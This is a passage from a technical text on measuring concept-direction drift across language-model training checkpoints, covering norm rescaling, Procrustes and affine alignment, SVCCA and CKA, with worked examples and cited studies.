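Dividing all of a checkpoint's activations by their mean norm or RMS can't change the cosine between concept directions, because it scales every vector from that checkpoint by the same factor. It does matter for quantities that depend on vector length, such as steering strength. If activations have a norm of 20 at an early checkpoint and 100 at a later one, a steering vector of length 10 is half the activation norm at the early checkpoint and a tenth of it at the later one.

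Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore set steering strength as a fraction of the norm:

h_new = h + f N v/‖v‖

Here h is the activation, f is the chosen fraction, and N is the mean norm at that layer of the model that receives the vector. They measured N at the last token of each prompt. For three of their four traits, they used f = 0.5 at every OLMo pretraining checkpoint. But the same fraction doesn't always have the same effect. With f = 0.5, the evil vector made the earliest Apertus checkpoints incoherent, so they used 0.2 up to 4.2 trillion tokens and 0.5 after that.

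The mean norm can also change for reasons unrelated to the concept. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates of size 1, its norm is 64. If one of them grows to 200, the norm rises to 210. A concept direction of length 5 then falls from 7.8% of the norm to 2.4%, although the separation between the classes hasn't changed.

Scale affects noise tests in the same way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added random noise to the activations of early OLMo-2 1B checkpoints and recorded the lowest noise level that pushed a moral-content probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers tolerated about 15 times as much noise as early layers at step 10,000 and about 7 times as much at step 36,000.

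However, the RMS of the activations grew about eightfold from early to late layers, so the same noise was much larger relative to the activations in the early layers. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled each layer to an RMS of 1, the ratio fell to about 2. He does not claim the remaining difference is real, because layers with the same RMS can still have differently shaped covariances. This compares layers, so it doesn't show how far any concept direction moved between checkpoints.

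Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that raw comparisons between checkpoints are unsafe even at a fixed layer, although he considers them safe and describes the scale problem as strictly cross-layer. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the average raw noise tolerance fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the normalised average changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. The raw values fell in early, middle and late layers. If each layer's scale had stayed constant during training, dividing by it could not have removed this shared decline.

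Scale also mattered between separately fine-tuned models. A model trained on repeated moral statements had an RMS about 10% lower than two models trained on natural text. The natural-text models tolerated 42% and 60% more noise than it did in raw units, and 28% and 36% more after normalisation. Reblitz-Richardson says that normalisation removed about two-thirds of the raw gap, but part of that reduction comes from the change of units, and the relative gap shrank by less.

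### One fixed transform or a new one at each checkpoint

Researchers can estimate the means and standard deviations at one checkpoint and apply them to both, or estimate them separately at each. The choice can matter more than the type of correction. In the second example, the standard deviation along the second axis was 0.1 at checkpoint s and 3 at checkpoint t. The same two directions then give three different results:

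| Scaling | Direction at s | Direction at t | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.1) | (1, 3) | 0.41 |
| Standard deviations from s for both | (1, 1) | (1, 30) | 0.73 |
| Each checkpoint's own standard deviations | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.00 |

A fixed transform measures how far the direction has moved in one set of units. It suits a monitor that developers trained on standardised activations and then froze, because the monitor includes the old means and standard deviations. The result depends on which checkpoint supplies the units, although in this example the units from t would also give a cosine of 0.73.

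Refitting the transform at each checkpoint shows whether the concept has moved relative to the spread of the activations at that checkpoint. But it removes changes in that spread, even when they are an important part of what the model has learned. It also adds estimation error, because the scales are estimated separately at each checkpoint. Fitting the transform on a large, fixed collection of general text reduces this error and keeps the choice of concept examples from affecting the units.

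## Procrustes and affine alignment

Rescaling activations doesn't undo a rotation, so a concept direction can still look unstable after every correction for scale. To estimate the rotation and discount it, researchers run the same inputs through both checkpoints, find the map that best carries the earlier activations onto the later ones, and apply that map to v_s before comparing it with v_t. The measured drift depends on which maps they allow and which text they use to fit them.

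### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. The steps are:

1. Run n inputs through both checkpoints to get X_s and X_t.
2. Centre each matrix.
3. Compute the d × d matrix X_sᵀX_t and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. U and V are orthogonal matrices, and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal.
4. Set R = UVᵀ.
5. Compute v_s and v_t from inputs that played no part in the fit, write them as rows, and take the cosine between v_sR and v_t.

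Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. Rotations don't change lengths, so the squared error ‖X_sR − X_t‖² equals ‖X_s‖² + ‖X_t‖² − 2T, where T is the sum of the products of matching entries in R and X_sᵀX_t. Only T depends on R, so the error is smallest when T is largest, which happens when R = UVᵀ.

Suppose four inputs are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at checkpoint s, and at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) at checkpoint t. The matrix X_sᵀX_t has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives R, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a 90-degree rotation that maps each input's position at s exactly onto its position at t. If training had also stretched the vertical axis at t by a factor of three, the 8 would become 24 but R would be the same, so Procrustes would remove the rotation and leave the stretch.

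High-variance axes have the most influence on the fit. If one axis has ten times the standard deviation of another at both checkpoints, it contributes 100 times as much to X_sᵀX_t, so outlier dimensions can largely determine R unless researchers rescale the axes first.

### From word meanings to checkpoints

This use of Procrustes alignment comes from historical linguistics. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) used a separate set of word vectors for each historical period. Training can rotate each set arbitrarily, which preserves the similarities between words within a period but makes it meaningless to compare a word's vectors across periods. Procrustes removes the rotation, and the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the word's aligned vectors then measures how far its meaning has moved. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting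 Words with Usage Change* (2021) still described this as the predominant approach.

Checkpoints of one training run start from the same coordinates, so the alignment matrix R between two of them reflects how training changed the model and is worth reporting in its own right. For historical word vectors, which are trained separately, R mostly reflects their different random initializations.

The linguists' experience with false drift applies more directly. Wang (2025), in *AETAS*, studied trial records from London's Old Bailey court and found that "justice" had moved by a cosine distance of 0.57 between the 1750s and the 1850s. To allow for noise, Wang trained vectors on random halves of each period's text, aligned the halves, and subtracted the average distance between them from the measured drift. Wang also ran a stricter test by shuffling the time labels. The p-values for the words under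 study ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, so none of the shifts clearly exceeded what shuffled data could produce. Wang treats this test as a conservative sanity check, but it shows that a large distance after alignment is not enough to establish a change.

Wang also trained a version in which each period's training continued from the previous one, much as a later checkpoint continues from an earlier one. In this version, "transportation" drifted by 0.14 between the 1750s and the 1850s, compared with 0.53 for separately trained vectors, though the two versions also had different settings. The word appeared 2,283 times in the earlier period but only 62 times in the later one, so there were few chances to update its vector. The effect should be weaker in transformer checkpoints, because a transformer's concept directions depend on weights that all its training text can change. But inheritance can still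 make a direction look stable only because the later training text rarely mentions the concept.

With a series of checkpoints, researchers can align each one to a fixed reference, or align neighbouring checkpoints and multiply the rotations together. Chaining the rotations keeps each fit easy, but the errors accumulate. In the Old Bailey data, the two methods ranked words by drift similarly (rank correlation 0.88).

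### Affine maps and their two rules

Affine alignment allows any linear map plus a shift:

x_t ≈ x_sA + b

where x_s and x_t are the activations of one input, written as rows. Ordinary least squares finds the matrix A and the vector b that minimise the squared error. The map can rotate, stretch or shear the space, so it removes more kinds of change than Procrustes does.

Mean differences and probe weights follow different rules under this map. For a mean difference, the shift cancels, so the aligned direction is v_sA.

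The aligned probe has to give each input the same score as the original probe. Inverting the map gives x_s ≈ (x_t − b)A⁻¹. If w_s is a column vector, the original score x_s w_s becomes x_t A⁻¹ w_s plus a constant, which goes into the probe's offset. The aligned weight vector is therefore A⁻¹ w_s.

For example, suppose A triples the horizontal axis, and the mean difference and the probe direction are both (1, 1) at checkpoint s. The mean difference becomes (3, 1) and the probe direction becomes (1/3, 1). This stretch alone puts the two directions 53 degrees apart.

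We can check the probe rule with two inputs. At checkpoint s, (2, 1) and (0, 3) both score 3. The stretch moves them to (6, 1) and (0, 3), and the probe (1/3, 1) still gives both a score of 3. Wrongly using (3, 1) would give scores of 19 and 3.

The rules agree for every direction only if A is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with uniform scaling, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Both kinds of direction can therefore be mapped the same way with Procrustes alignment, but not with a general affine map. Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on probes moved between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Probes moved into Gemma achieved 86% to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes under the correct rule, but only −10% to 17% under the mean-difference rule. The loss was smaller for the other pairs of models, so the mistake won't always be obvious.

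Inverting a fitted A can also magnify its errors. If the fit has shrunk some axis to a tenth of its proper size, the inverse expands that axis tenfold. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a second map in the opposite direction, from t to s in our notation, and used its matrix in place of A⁻¹. They did this with models of different widths, for which no inverse existed, but the approach also makes sense for checkpoints of equal width.

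### Good fits to unrelated data

Alignment makes directions look more stable partly by design. If the whole space rotates by 30 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1 after Procrustes alignment, even though a probe frozen at the earlier checkpoint is now 30 degrees off. An affine map would also undo the stretch that separated sentiment from formality in the film-review example, though a researcher might consider that stretch real learning.

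An affine map can also overfit. It has d + 1 free parameters for each coordinate of x_t, one for every entry of x_s and one for the shift. If the number of inputs is at most d + 1, the map can fit their activations exactly, barring coincidences such as duplicate inputs, even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. A model of width 4,096 therefore gives a perfect fit on any 4,097 texts. With twice as many texts, a map fitted to pure noise still explains about half of the variance in the data used to fit it, but its R² on new inputs is about −1.

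A rotation has fewer than half as many free parameters, but it overfits too. It can almost match two unrelated clouds of n points in d dimensions if n is far below d and each cloud is drawn from a distribution that is equally wide in all dimensions. The points in each cloud are then nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and a rotation can carry any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other. For n up to d, random-matrix theory gives a cosine of about 1 − n/(4d) between the aligned clouds when each cloud's matrix is flattened into one long vector.

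| Inputs used to fit R, at a width of 4,096 | Cosine on those inputs | Cosine on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 40,960 | 0.27 | 0 |

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) studied this bias formally in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. The standard estimate of the distance between two aligned representations is too low when inputs are scarce, and it varies little from sample to sample, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias. Under their upper bound on the error, doubling the number of dimensions requires four times as many inputs to compensate, while the worst case they could construct requires twice as many. They also propose an estimator with less bias but more variance.

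Real activations vary more in some dimensions than in others, so a fitted rotation has fewer effective dimensions in which to overfit. But a concept direction may lie along the low-variance axes, where the fit is least reliable.

The danger is greatest when researchers fit the map on the same examples that define the concept. The mean difference v_s is a weighted sum of the rows of X_s, so if X_sR nearly equals X_t row by row, v_sR will usually be close to v_t too. With 100 labelled texts and thousands of dimensions, an aligned cosine near 1 is then almost guaranteed.

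Computing the directions from new examples removes this guarantee, but too few fitting inputs can then create false drift. After centring, 500 inputs span at most 499 dimensions. The data don't determine what R does in the remaining dimensions, so the software fills in an arbitrary rotation there. If the two checkpoints are identical but 40% of the squared length of v_s lies outside the span of the fitting inputs, the aligned cosine will be only about 0.6, a false drift of 53 degrees.

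### Which text to fit on

More data can't fix every problem with fitting on concept examples. Suppose a concept moves from the horizontal axis to the vertical axis between checkpoints, while all other content stays fixed. The other content has variance 1 along each axis, and the concept adds +k or −k to each text's position along the concept's axis. With unlimited data, X_sᵀX_t is proportional to a matrix with rows (1, k²) and (0, 1), and the best rotation has an angle of arctan(k²/2).

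When the map is fitted on concept examples with k = 3, this angle is 77 degrees. The concept turned by 90 degrees relative to everything else, so the map removes most of the movement that the researcher wanted to measure, leaving only 13 degrees (a cosine of 0.98). When the map is fitted on neutral text, where the concept barely varies (k = 0.3), the angle is under 3 degrees and the aligned cosine is 0.04.

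Testing the map on new concept examples wouldn't reveal this, because the concept has moved in the same way in those examples, so the map would still fit them well. A better design fits the map on general text, measures its error on held-out general text, and uses labelled examples only to compute the concept directions.

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used a design of this kind to test whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They trained 40 small language models and aligned pairs of them with Procrustes on 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white, and measured how much the placements differed between aligned models. The baseline was the difference between English-only models trained with different random seeds. Bilingual and English-only models differed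 by more than this baseline in all 32 comparisons, although some of the estimates for individual languages were very uncertain.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that a good fit in one part of the network can hide a difference in another. After alignment, the excess disagreement was close to zero in token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It was larger in the layers above and on average peaked in the middle of the network, even with a new rotation fitted at each layer. Researchers comparing checkpoints should likewise fit the map at the layer where they measure the concept.

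An affine map usually also needs a ridge penalty, which adds α times the sum of A's squared entries to the error. This discourages large entries that mainly fit noise. Researchers choose α by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the lowest error on held-out text.

The penalty shrinks low-variance axes more than high-variance ones, so the fitted map A can turn concept directions even when the two checkpoints are identical and the correct map is the identity matrix. For example, if the variances along two axes are 9 and 1 and α equals the number of inputs, A multiplies those axes by 0.9 and 0.5, which turns the direction (1, 1) by 16 degrees.

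For checkpoints of one run, penalising the squared entries of A − I instead would avoid this false drift. The map would then stay at the identity unless the data supported a change, which is a sensible default for models from the same run. With too little data, though, the aligned cosine would stay close to the raw cosine, and real rotations would remain uncorrected.

### Results between different models

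The best recent evidence on maps fitted to neutral text comes from comparisons between different models, not between checkpoints of one run. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used affine maps to move probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker later studied three model families, fitting ridge-penalised maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels and choosing the penalty on another 3,200.

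Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. These percentages make the transfer look slightly better than it was, because the target's AUC was close to its maximum of 1, where large differences in class separation barely change AUC. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the class separation. Transferred mean-difference directions kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own directions.

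For measuring drift, the geometry matters more than the performance. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, the mapped mean difference had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.81 with the target model's own. To get a baseline for arbitrary contrasts, Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels in the source model and mapped the resulting directions. The 95th percentile of their cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. Whether an aligned cosine of 0.6 exceeds this baseline can therefore depend on the pair of models.

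In the other two combinations, which both mapped a sentiment direction into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 and −0.02, but the mapped directions had about 70% of the steering effect of Gemma's own. A low cosine, whether raw or after alignment, doesn't show that a direction has stopped working.

The maps also fitted concept text less well than neutral text, with an R² of 0.13 to 0.47 on the truthfulness and sentiment examples, compared with 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text. This is the main drawback of fitting on neutral text. If a concept varies little in the text used to fit a map, the map may be inaccurate for that concept, and the researcher may mistake the map's error for drift. Reporting the held-out error on both kinds of text shows how serious the problem is.

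Checkpoints of one run should be easier to map onto each other than models from three companies, but these percentages don't show how much easier. The experiment suggests that the extra freedom of an affine map isn't always necessary. Procrustes maps fitted on the same text transferred probes about as well as affine maps in 10 of the 12 combinations, and did worse only when moving sentiment probes into Gemma.

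### When a rotation is enough

Rotations preserve all dot products, so if the dot products between activations have changed a lot, no rotation can align the checkpoints well. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved a result in the other direction. Take the dot product of every pair of inputs at each checkpoint. If the average squared change in these dot products is at most δ², the best rotation or reflection leaves an average squared distance of at most

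√(2d) · δ

between each aligned activation and its counterpart. The result doesn't require centred activations, and the researchers give an example that reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter general bound with the same form is possible.

However, the guarantee is weak at the width of a language model. If all activations have length 1 and d is 4,096, √(2d) is about 91, so guaranteeing an average squared distance of at most 0.1 (a cosine of 0.95) requires δ to be at most about 0.001. If δ is above 0.022, the bound exceeds 2, the average squared distance between unrelated unit vectors, and guarantees nothing useful. The actual alignment may still be good, since the bound describes the worst case.

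An individual concept can also move substantially even when the average error is small. If activations have length 100 and a mean difference has length 5, an average error of 5 per activation is only 5% of their length, but it could include all of the concept's movement. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that the Procrustes distance limits how much the outputs of linear decoders can differ between two representations, but this limit applies to an average over decoding tasks, so a single concept can exceed it.

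Maystre and colleagues also compared rotations with unrestricted linear maps on film recommendations. For each of four consecutive months, they trained a new version of a recommender system on the preceding six months of ratings, then aligned later versions with a fixed earlier one. Rotations worked better than unrestricted maps, both for finding similar films and for reusing classifiers that predicted a film's genre. For the classifiers, though, starting each new version from the old embeddings worked even better, with no alignment afterwards. This last result is what we would expect if starting from an earlier version keeps the coordinates usable, though film embeddings are much simpler than transformer activations.

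### Separating common from concept-specific movement

We can judge much better whether a concept has moved by itself or along with everything else if we combine four measurements: the raw cosine, the aligned cosine, the size of the rotation, and the angles among several concepts at each checkpoint. A single alignment can't settle the question, and even these four may not.

*Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of word meanings in Sinhala, reports the size of the rotation, ‖R − I‖, alongside the error that remains after alignment. ‖R − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I. It is 0 if R leaves everything in place and, at a width of 4,096, about 33 if R turns every plane by 30 degrees and about 91 if R is a random rotation.

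This overall size can be misleading for a single concept. Rotating one plane by 90 degrees gives a value of only 2, but makes a concept direction in that plane perpendicular to where it started. When R is poorly determined, its arbitrary part can also make the value large. Researchers should therefore also report the cosine between v_s and v_sR, which shows how far the fitted rotation turns the concept itself.

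Suppose the raw cosine between v_s and v_t is 0.72, an angle of 44 degrees. If the fitted rotation turns v_s by 40 degrees and leaves it 14 degrees from v_t, most of the movement is shared across the whole space. If the rotation turns v_s by only 5 degrees, nearly all of the movement is specific to the concept, or comes from noise or a poorly fitted rotation.

The angles between concept directions provide a check that needs no map, because rotating all the directions together preserves these angles. Sampling noise or a set of neutral examples shared by all the concepts can change them, so reliability estimates matter as they do for raw cosine.

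| Raw cosine | Cosine after Procrustes | Cosine after affine alignment | Angles among concepts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Unchanged | Little movement |
| Low | High | High | Unchanged | The space has rotated |
| Low | Low | High | Changed | The space has stretched or sheared |
| Low | Low | Low | Changed | The concept has moved relative to other content, or the estimates or maps are poor |

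The table applies when the samples of neutral text are large and the directions come from separate examples. "High" means close to the maximum that the directions' reliability allows, not close to 1.

These measurements are still needed when many concepts drift by similar amounts. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracks concept directions as a model is trained with reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, the directions it plots for one layer had all moved by a cosine distance of between 0.018 and 0.033, or 11 to 15 degrees. They included directions for concepts as different as "breakfast", "police" and "funny".

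Such a narrow range of drift values is equally consistent with a common rotation and with independent changes of similar size. If each concept direction turned 13 degrees independently and at random, the drift values would look the same. But the angles between concepts would change slightly, and a rotation fitted on neutral text would not realign the directions between checkpoints.

### Harmfulness directions in OLMo 3

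An exploratory forum report that has not been peer reviewed gives the most detailed example of concepts that move together during pretraining. It tracks seven categories of harm (discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence) through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from the untrained model to the final chat version. The direction for each category is the mean difference at layer 15 between about 1,000 harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

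The matrices of raw cosines between checkpoints were almost identical for all seven categories. Each had three blocks of similar directions: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and most of it persisted in the later versions. The authors conclude that the drift came from changes to the whole representation rather than from separate learning about each kind of harm.

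Their comparison of the angles between categories supports this view. The angles changed most between the untrained model and step 100,000, then became much more stable. A rotation shared by all the categories would produce both the low raw cosines and the stable angles.

But the seven category directions can also move together without the rest of the space rotating. Suppose each direction is the sum of a general part g, which all seven share, and a specific part of its own. The parts are all perpendicular to one another, and g has a squared length of 3 while each specific part has a squared length of 1, so the cosine between any two categories is 0.75. If training changes only g, replacing it with a vector of the same length that is perpendicular to g and to every specific part, each category's cosine with its earlier self falls to 0.25, while the cosine between categories stays at 0.75.

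The directions probably share a large component because of how the prompts were chosen. All the harmless prompts came from one dataset and all the harmful ones from another, so any difference in style or wording between the two datasets affects every direction. Two of the paper's results suggest this. The directions separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly even in the untrained model, which can't have learned what harm is. For some categories, performance early in training also fell substantially when the test prompts were rewritten with different vocabulary. The synchronised drift could therefore reflect a change in how OLMo represents these stylistic differences.

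The authors also found that the centres of the harmful and harmless classes all moved in bursts at the same checkpoints. This suggests a change that extends beyond harmful text. However, a shift in the overall mean would also move every centre together, and it cancels out of a mean difference, so these bursts alone can't explain why the directions turned.

At the SFT stage, the directions for privacy violation and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a general harmfulness direction. This is evidence against a pure rotation, which would have preserved those angles. An affine map could explain the change, as could separate movement in those two categories.

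The report compares only raw directions, leaving open whether the post-training shift is mainly a rotation and whether one common map between checkpoints could explain most of the change. The released directions are enough to check which angles changed, but not to fit a map of the whole space. Fitting one would require activations from the base and SFT models on a large amount of neutral text. Researchers could then test whether a map fitted without any harmful prompts carries the seven directions to their new positions. Adding directions for unrelated concepts, such as sentiment or verb tense, would show whether they also turned.

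## SVCCA and CKA

Procrustes and affine alignment map a concept direction from one checkpoint to the other. SVCCA and CKA give one score for how similar the whole activation matrices X_s and X_t are, so they don't directly measure whether one concept's direction, such as sentiment's, has drifted. Either score can be close to 1 after the model has lost its sentiment direction, and CKA can be close to 0 when that direction has not moved. They are better suited to detecting when the representation as a whole changes, although researchers can adapt both to a single concept.

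### How SVCCA works

SVCCA stands for singular vector canonical correlation analysis. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each coordinate of a layer as a list of n numbers, one for each input. The method has four steps:

1. Centre X_s and X_t, find the principal components of each, and keep the largest components until they hold 99% of the variance.
2. Find one weighted sum of the components kept at s, and one of those kept at t, whose values across the inputs correlate as strongly as possible.
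3. Find more pairs in the same way, with each new weighted sum uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own checkpoint, until one checkpoint runs out of components.
4. Average the correlations.

For example, if the correlations are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the SVCCA score is 0.7. Steps 2 and 3 are canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a much older statistical method. The correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between subspaces of the n-dimensional space of inputs, rather than of activation space, so rotating the activation space doesn't change them.

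CCA alone gives the same score after any invertible linear map, because its weights can undo the map. The 99% cut in step 1 makes SVCCA slightly sensitive to some of these maps. Raghu and colleagues compared layers before and after batch normalisation, which rescales each channel. The scores were just below 1, because the rescaling had changed which directions held 99% of the variance.

They also used SVCCA to study training. They trained a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and compared every layer at several points in training with every layer of the same network after training. Layers closer to the input generally reached their final form first, except for the very top layers. They then tried freezing layers one by one during training, starting with those closest to the input, which saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy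 on new images.

Rising similarity to the final state is weak evidence of convergence, as it is with raw cosine. The order in which similarity rises across layers is more informative, because every layer's curve ends at the same value. But this order describes whole layers, so a particular concept could still be changing in a layer that has mostly settled.

### What the 99% cut removes

Raghu and colleagues dropped low-variance directions because they found that many were mostly noise. In one layer with 512 coordinates, keeping only the top 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. However, that network only had to sort images into ten classes, and a language model represents far more concepts. *Concepts Whisper* gives evidence that word-level concepts tend to lie outside the highest-variance axes, which suggests that dropping low-variance directions could remove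 some of these concepts.

If a concept lies along a single component, the cut removes it when that component and all the smaller ones together hold no more than 1% of the variance. For example, if two classes are equally common, a distance of 5 between their means adds 5²/4, or 6.25, to the variance. If the total variance is 2,500, the concept's share is 0.25%, and the cut removes it unless the smaller components hold more than 0.75%.

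Suppose the concept grows during training, so that SVCCA drops it at checkpoint s but keeps it at checkpoint t, and nothing else changes. Every component kept at s has a perfect match at t. SVCCA averages over only as many pairs as the smaller set has components, so the score is 1 even though the model has learned a concept. Raghu and colleagues point out a related weakness of CCA. A 50-dimensional representation has the same correlations with a 200-dimensional one that contains it, whether the other 150 dimensions are noise or useful features. SVCCA's cut can remove the noise, but the average over the 50 pairs is 1 in both cases.

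A concept direction that remains after the SVD truncation still has little influence on the SVCCA score. If SVCCA keeps 500 components and the correlation for one of them falls from 1 to 0 while the others stay at 1, the score falls only to 0.998.

The number of components kept also depends on what "99%" refers to. The main text of the 2017 paper refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in its appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Suppose one axis has a standard deviation of 100 and 99 others have a standard deviation of 1. The large axis holds 99.02% of the variance, so the variance rule keeps only that axis. The same axis accounts for about half of the summed singular values, so the singular-value rule keeps 99 of the 100 components.

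Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average of the correlations instead of a plain one. The weights favour directions that account for more of the original activations (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*). If two correlations are 1 and 0.5 and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, PWCCA gives 0.95, while the plain average is 0.75. This weighting reduces the influence of noise without a sharp cut-off, but it also gives a low-variance concept very little weight.

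### Correlating the scores for one concept

We can get a measure for a single concept from the formula that CCA maximises:

aᵀC_st b / √(aᵀC_ss a × bᵀC_tt b)

Here a and b are the weight vectors, C_ss and C_tt are the covariance matrices of the activations at each checkpoint, and C_st holds the covariances between coordinates at s and coordinates at t. CCA searches for the best a and b. If we instead set a = v_s and b = v_t, the formula becomes an ordinary correlation:

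concept-score correlation = corr(X_s v_s, X_t v_t)

X_s v_s contains each input's score at checkpoint s, which is how far its activation extends along the concept direction. X_t v_t contains the scores at checkpoint t. The correlation between the two is high if inputs that score high at one checkpoint also score high at the other. Computing it requires the same inputs at both checkpoints, but the two activation spaces don't need to be aligned, because the correlation never compares the coordinates of v_s with those of v_t. If the activations and the concept direction rotate together, the scores don't change and the correlation is 1.

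The correlation between old and new scores also ignores stretching for a probe direction that follows the probe rule, but generally not for a mean difference. If X_t = X_s A, the probe direction becomes A⁻¹w_s. The new scores are X_s A A⁻¹w_s = X_s w_s, so the correlation is 1. A mean difference becomes Aᵀv_s, so its new scores are X_s AAᵀv_s. For example, suppose v_s is (1, 1), the coordinates x and y are uncorrelated with equal variance, and training triples x. The old score is x + y and the new one is 9x + y, with a correlation of 0.78.

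The correlation can also be high for two very different directions. Suppose the activations are identical at both checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (0.3, 0.95) and (0.3, −0.95) have a cosine of −0.82, but their scores have a correlation of +0.82 because the first axis contributes most of the variance in both sets of scores.

Using labelled inputs also inflates the correlation. If the two classes are equally common and lie four within-class standard deviations apart at both checkpoints, the gap between them produces a correlation of 0.80 even when the scores within each class are unrelated. Subtracting each class's mean from its scores before computing the correlation removes this effect. The correlation then measures how similarly the two directions rank reviews with the same label, such as which positive reviews are the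 most positive. This is a much harder test than whether both directions separate positive reviews from negative ones.

We can also fix only one side of the comparison. Raghu and colleagues did this with a network trained on ImageNet, a large image collection, by comparing its output for one class at a time with each layer. The output for "firetruck" became predictable in earlier layers than the outputs for four dog breeds. To compare checkpoints s and t, we could fix the old scores X_s v_s and find the direction at t that best reproduces them. If that direction reproduces the scores well but v_t doesn't, the model still has the old information, but along a different direction from v_t. Finding the best direction is a linear regression, so it needs many more inputs than dimensions, or a penalty and held-out inputs, to avoid overfitting.

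### How linear CKA works

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't search for matching directions. For centred activations, the linear version is:

CKA = ‖X_tᵀX_s‖²_F / (‖X_sᵀX_s‖_F × ‖X_tᵀX_t‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Another way to calculate it makes the meaning clearer. At each checkpoint, take the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations and arrange the results in an n × n table. If we write out each table as one long vector, CKA is the cosine between the two vectors. A high score means that pairs of inputs with large dot products at s also tend to have large dot products at t.

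Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, and multiplying all the activations by one number multiplies the whole table of dot products, so neither changes CKA. Stretching one axis changes CKA by an amount that depends on the axis. For four inputs with activations at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the CKA between the original and stretched activations is 0.98 after tripling the horizontal axis, which has the larger variance, and 0.62 after tripling the vertical axis.

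If the CKA is exactly 1, X_t is a rotated or reflected copy of X_s, up to scale, so the mean difference between any two groups of these inputs undergoes the same rotation or reflection. After Procrustes alignment, every such direction would have a cosine of 1 with its earlier version. The raw cosines could still be low, as in the comparison of two separately trained vision transformers by Son and colleagues. But even a CKA of 0.999 doesn't guarantee that an individual concept's cosine will be close to 1 after alignment.

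### Why large components dominate CKA

Suppose that the principal components at checkpoint s have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and that training deletes component k and changes nothing else. The matrix X_sᵀX_s is then diagonal in the principal axes, with entries proportional to the variances. The numerator of CKA is the sum of λ² over the remaining components. The denominator is the square root of that sum multiplied by the square root of the sum over all components. Dividing gives:

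CKA after deletion = √(1 − λ_k² / Σλ²)

Suppose the concept accounts for 1% of the variance, one unrelated axis accounts for half, and the rest is spread thinly over many axes. Σλ² is then about 0.5² + 0.01², or 0.2501, because the small remaining terms add almost nothing when squared. If the model loses the concept completely, CKA between the checkpoints before and after the loss is √(1 − 0.0001/0.2501), or about 0.9998, which is too small a change to see on a graph of CKA through training.

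We can also solve the formula for the deleted component's variance. With the same dominant axis, a CKA of 0.99 is consistent with deleting a component that held 7% of the variance. The problem is worse with a dominant axis but also occurs without one. If 100 components each held 1% of the variance, deleting one would still leave CKA at 0.995.

Large components can also make a stable concept look unstable. Suppose all the activations vary equally along 100 axes at checkpoint s, and by checkpoint t the standard deviation along one of them has grown a hundredfold. A concept direction in the space spanned by the other 99 axes hasn't moved, but CKA falls to 0.10. SVCCA, if it keeps 99% of the variance, gives almost 1 for the same checkpoints, because it keeps only the enlarged axis at t and finds nearly the same axis in the subspace it keeps at s. Neither score is based on the part of the representation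 that contains the concept.

### CKA compared with angular Procrustes

Procrustes alignment can also produce a score for whole representations. After finding the best rotation, we write each matrix as one long vector and take the cosine between the two vectors. Angular Procrustes converts this cosine to an angle θ in radians and computes the score as 1 − 2θ/π, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

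Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared how CKA and angular Procrustes respond to changes in a single component. They replaced the component with random noise of the same variance, which is slightly different from deleting it. The two cosines are then approximately:

CKA ≈ 1 − λ_k² / Σλ²

Procrustes cosine ≈ 1 − λ_k / Σλ

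CKA depends on the square of the component's variance because it sums squared singular values, while the Procrustes cosine sums the singular values themselves. Tests on five sets of monkey brain recordings matched both formulas. The table applies the formulas to a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance when another axis accounts for half.
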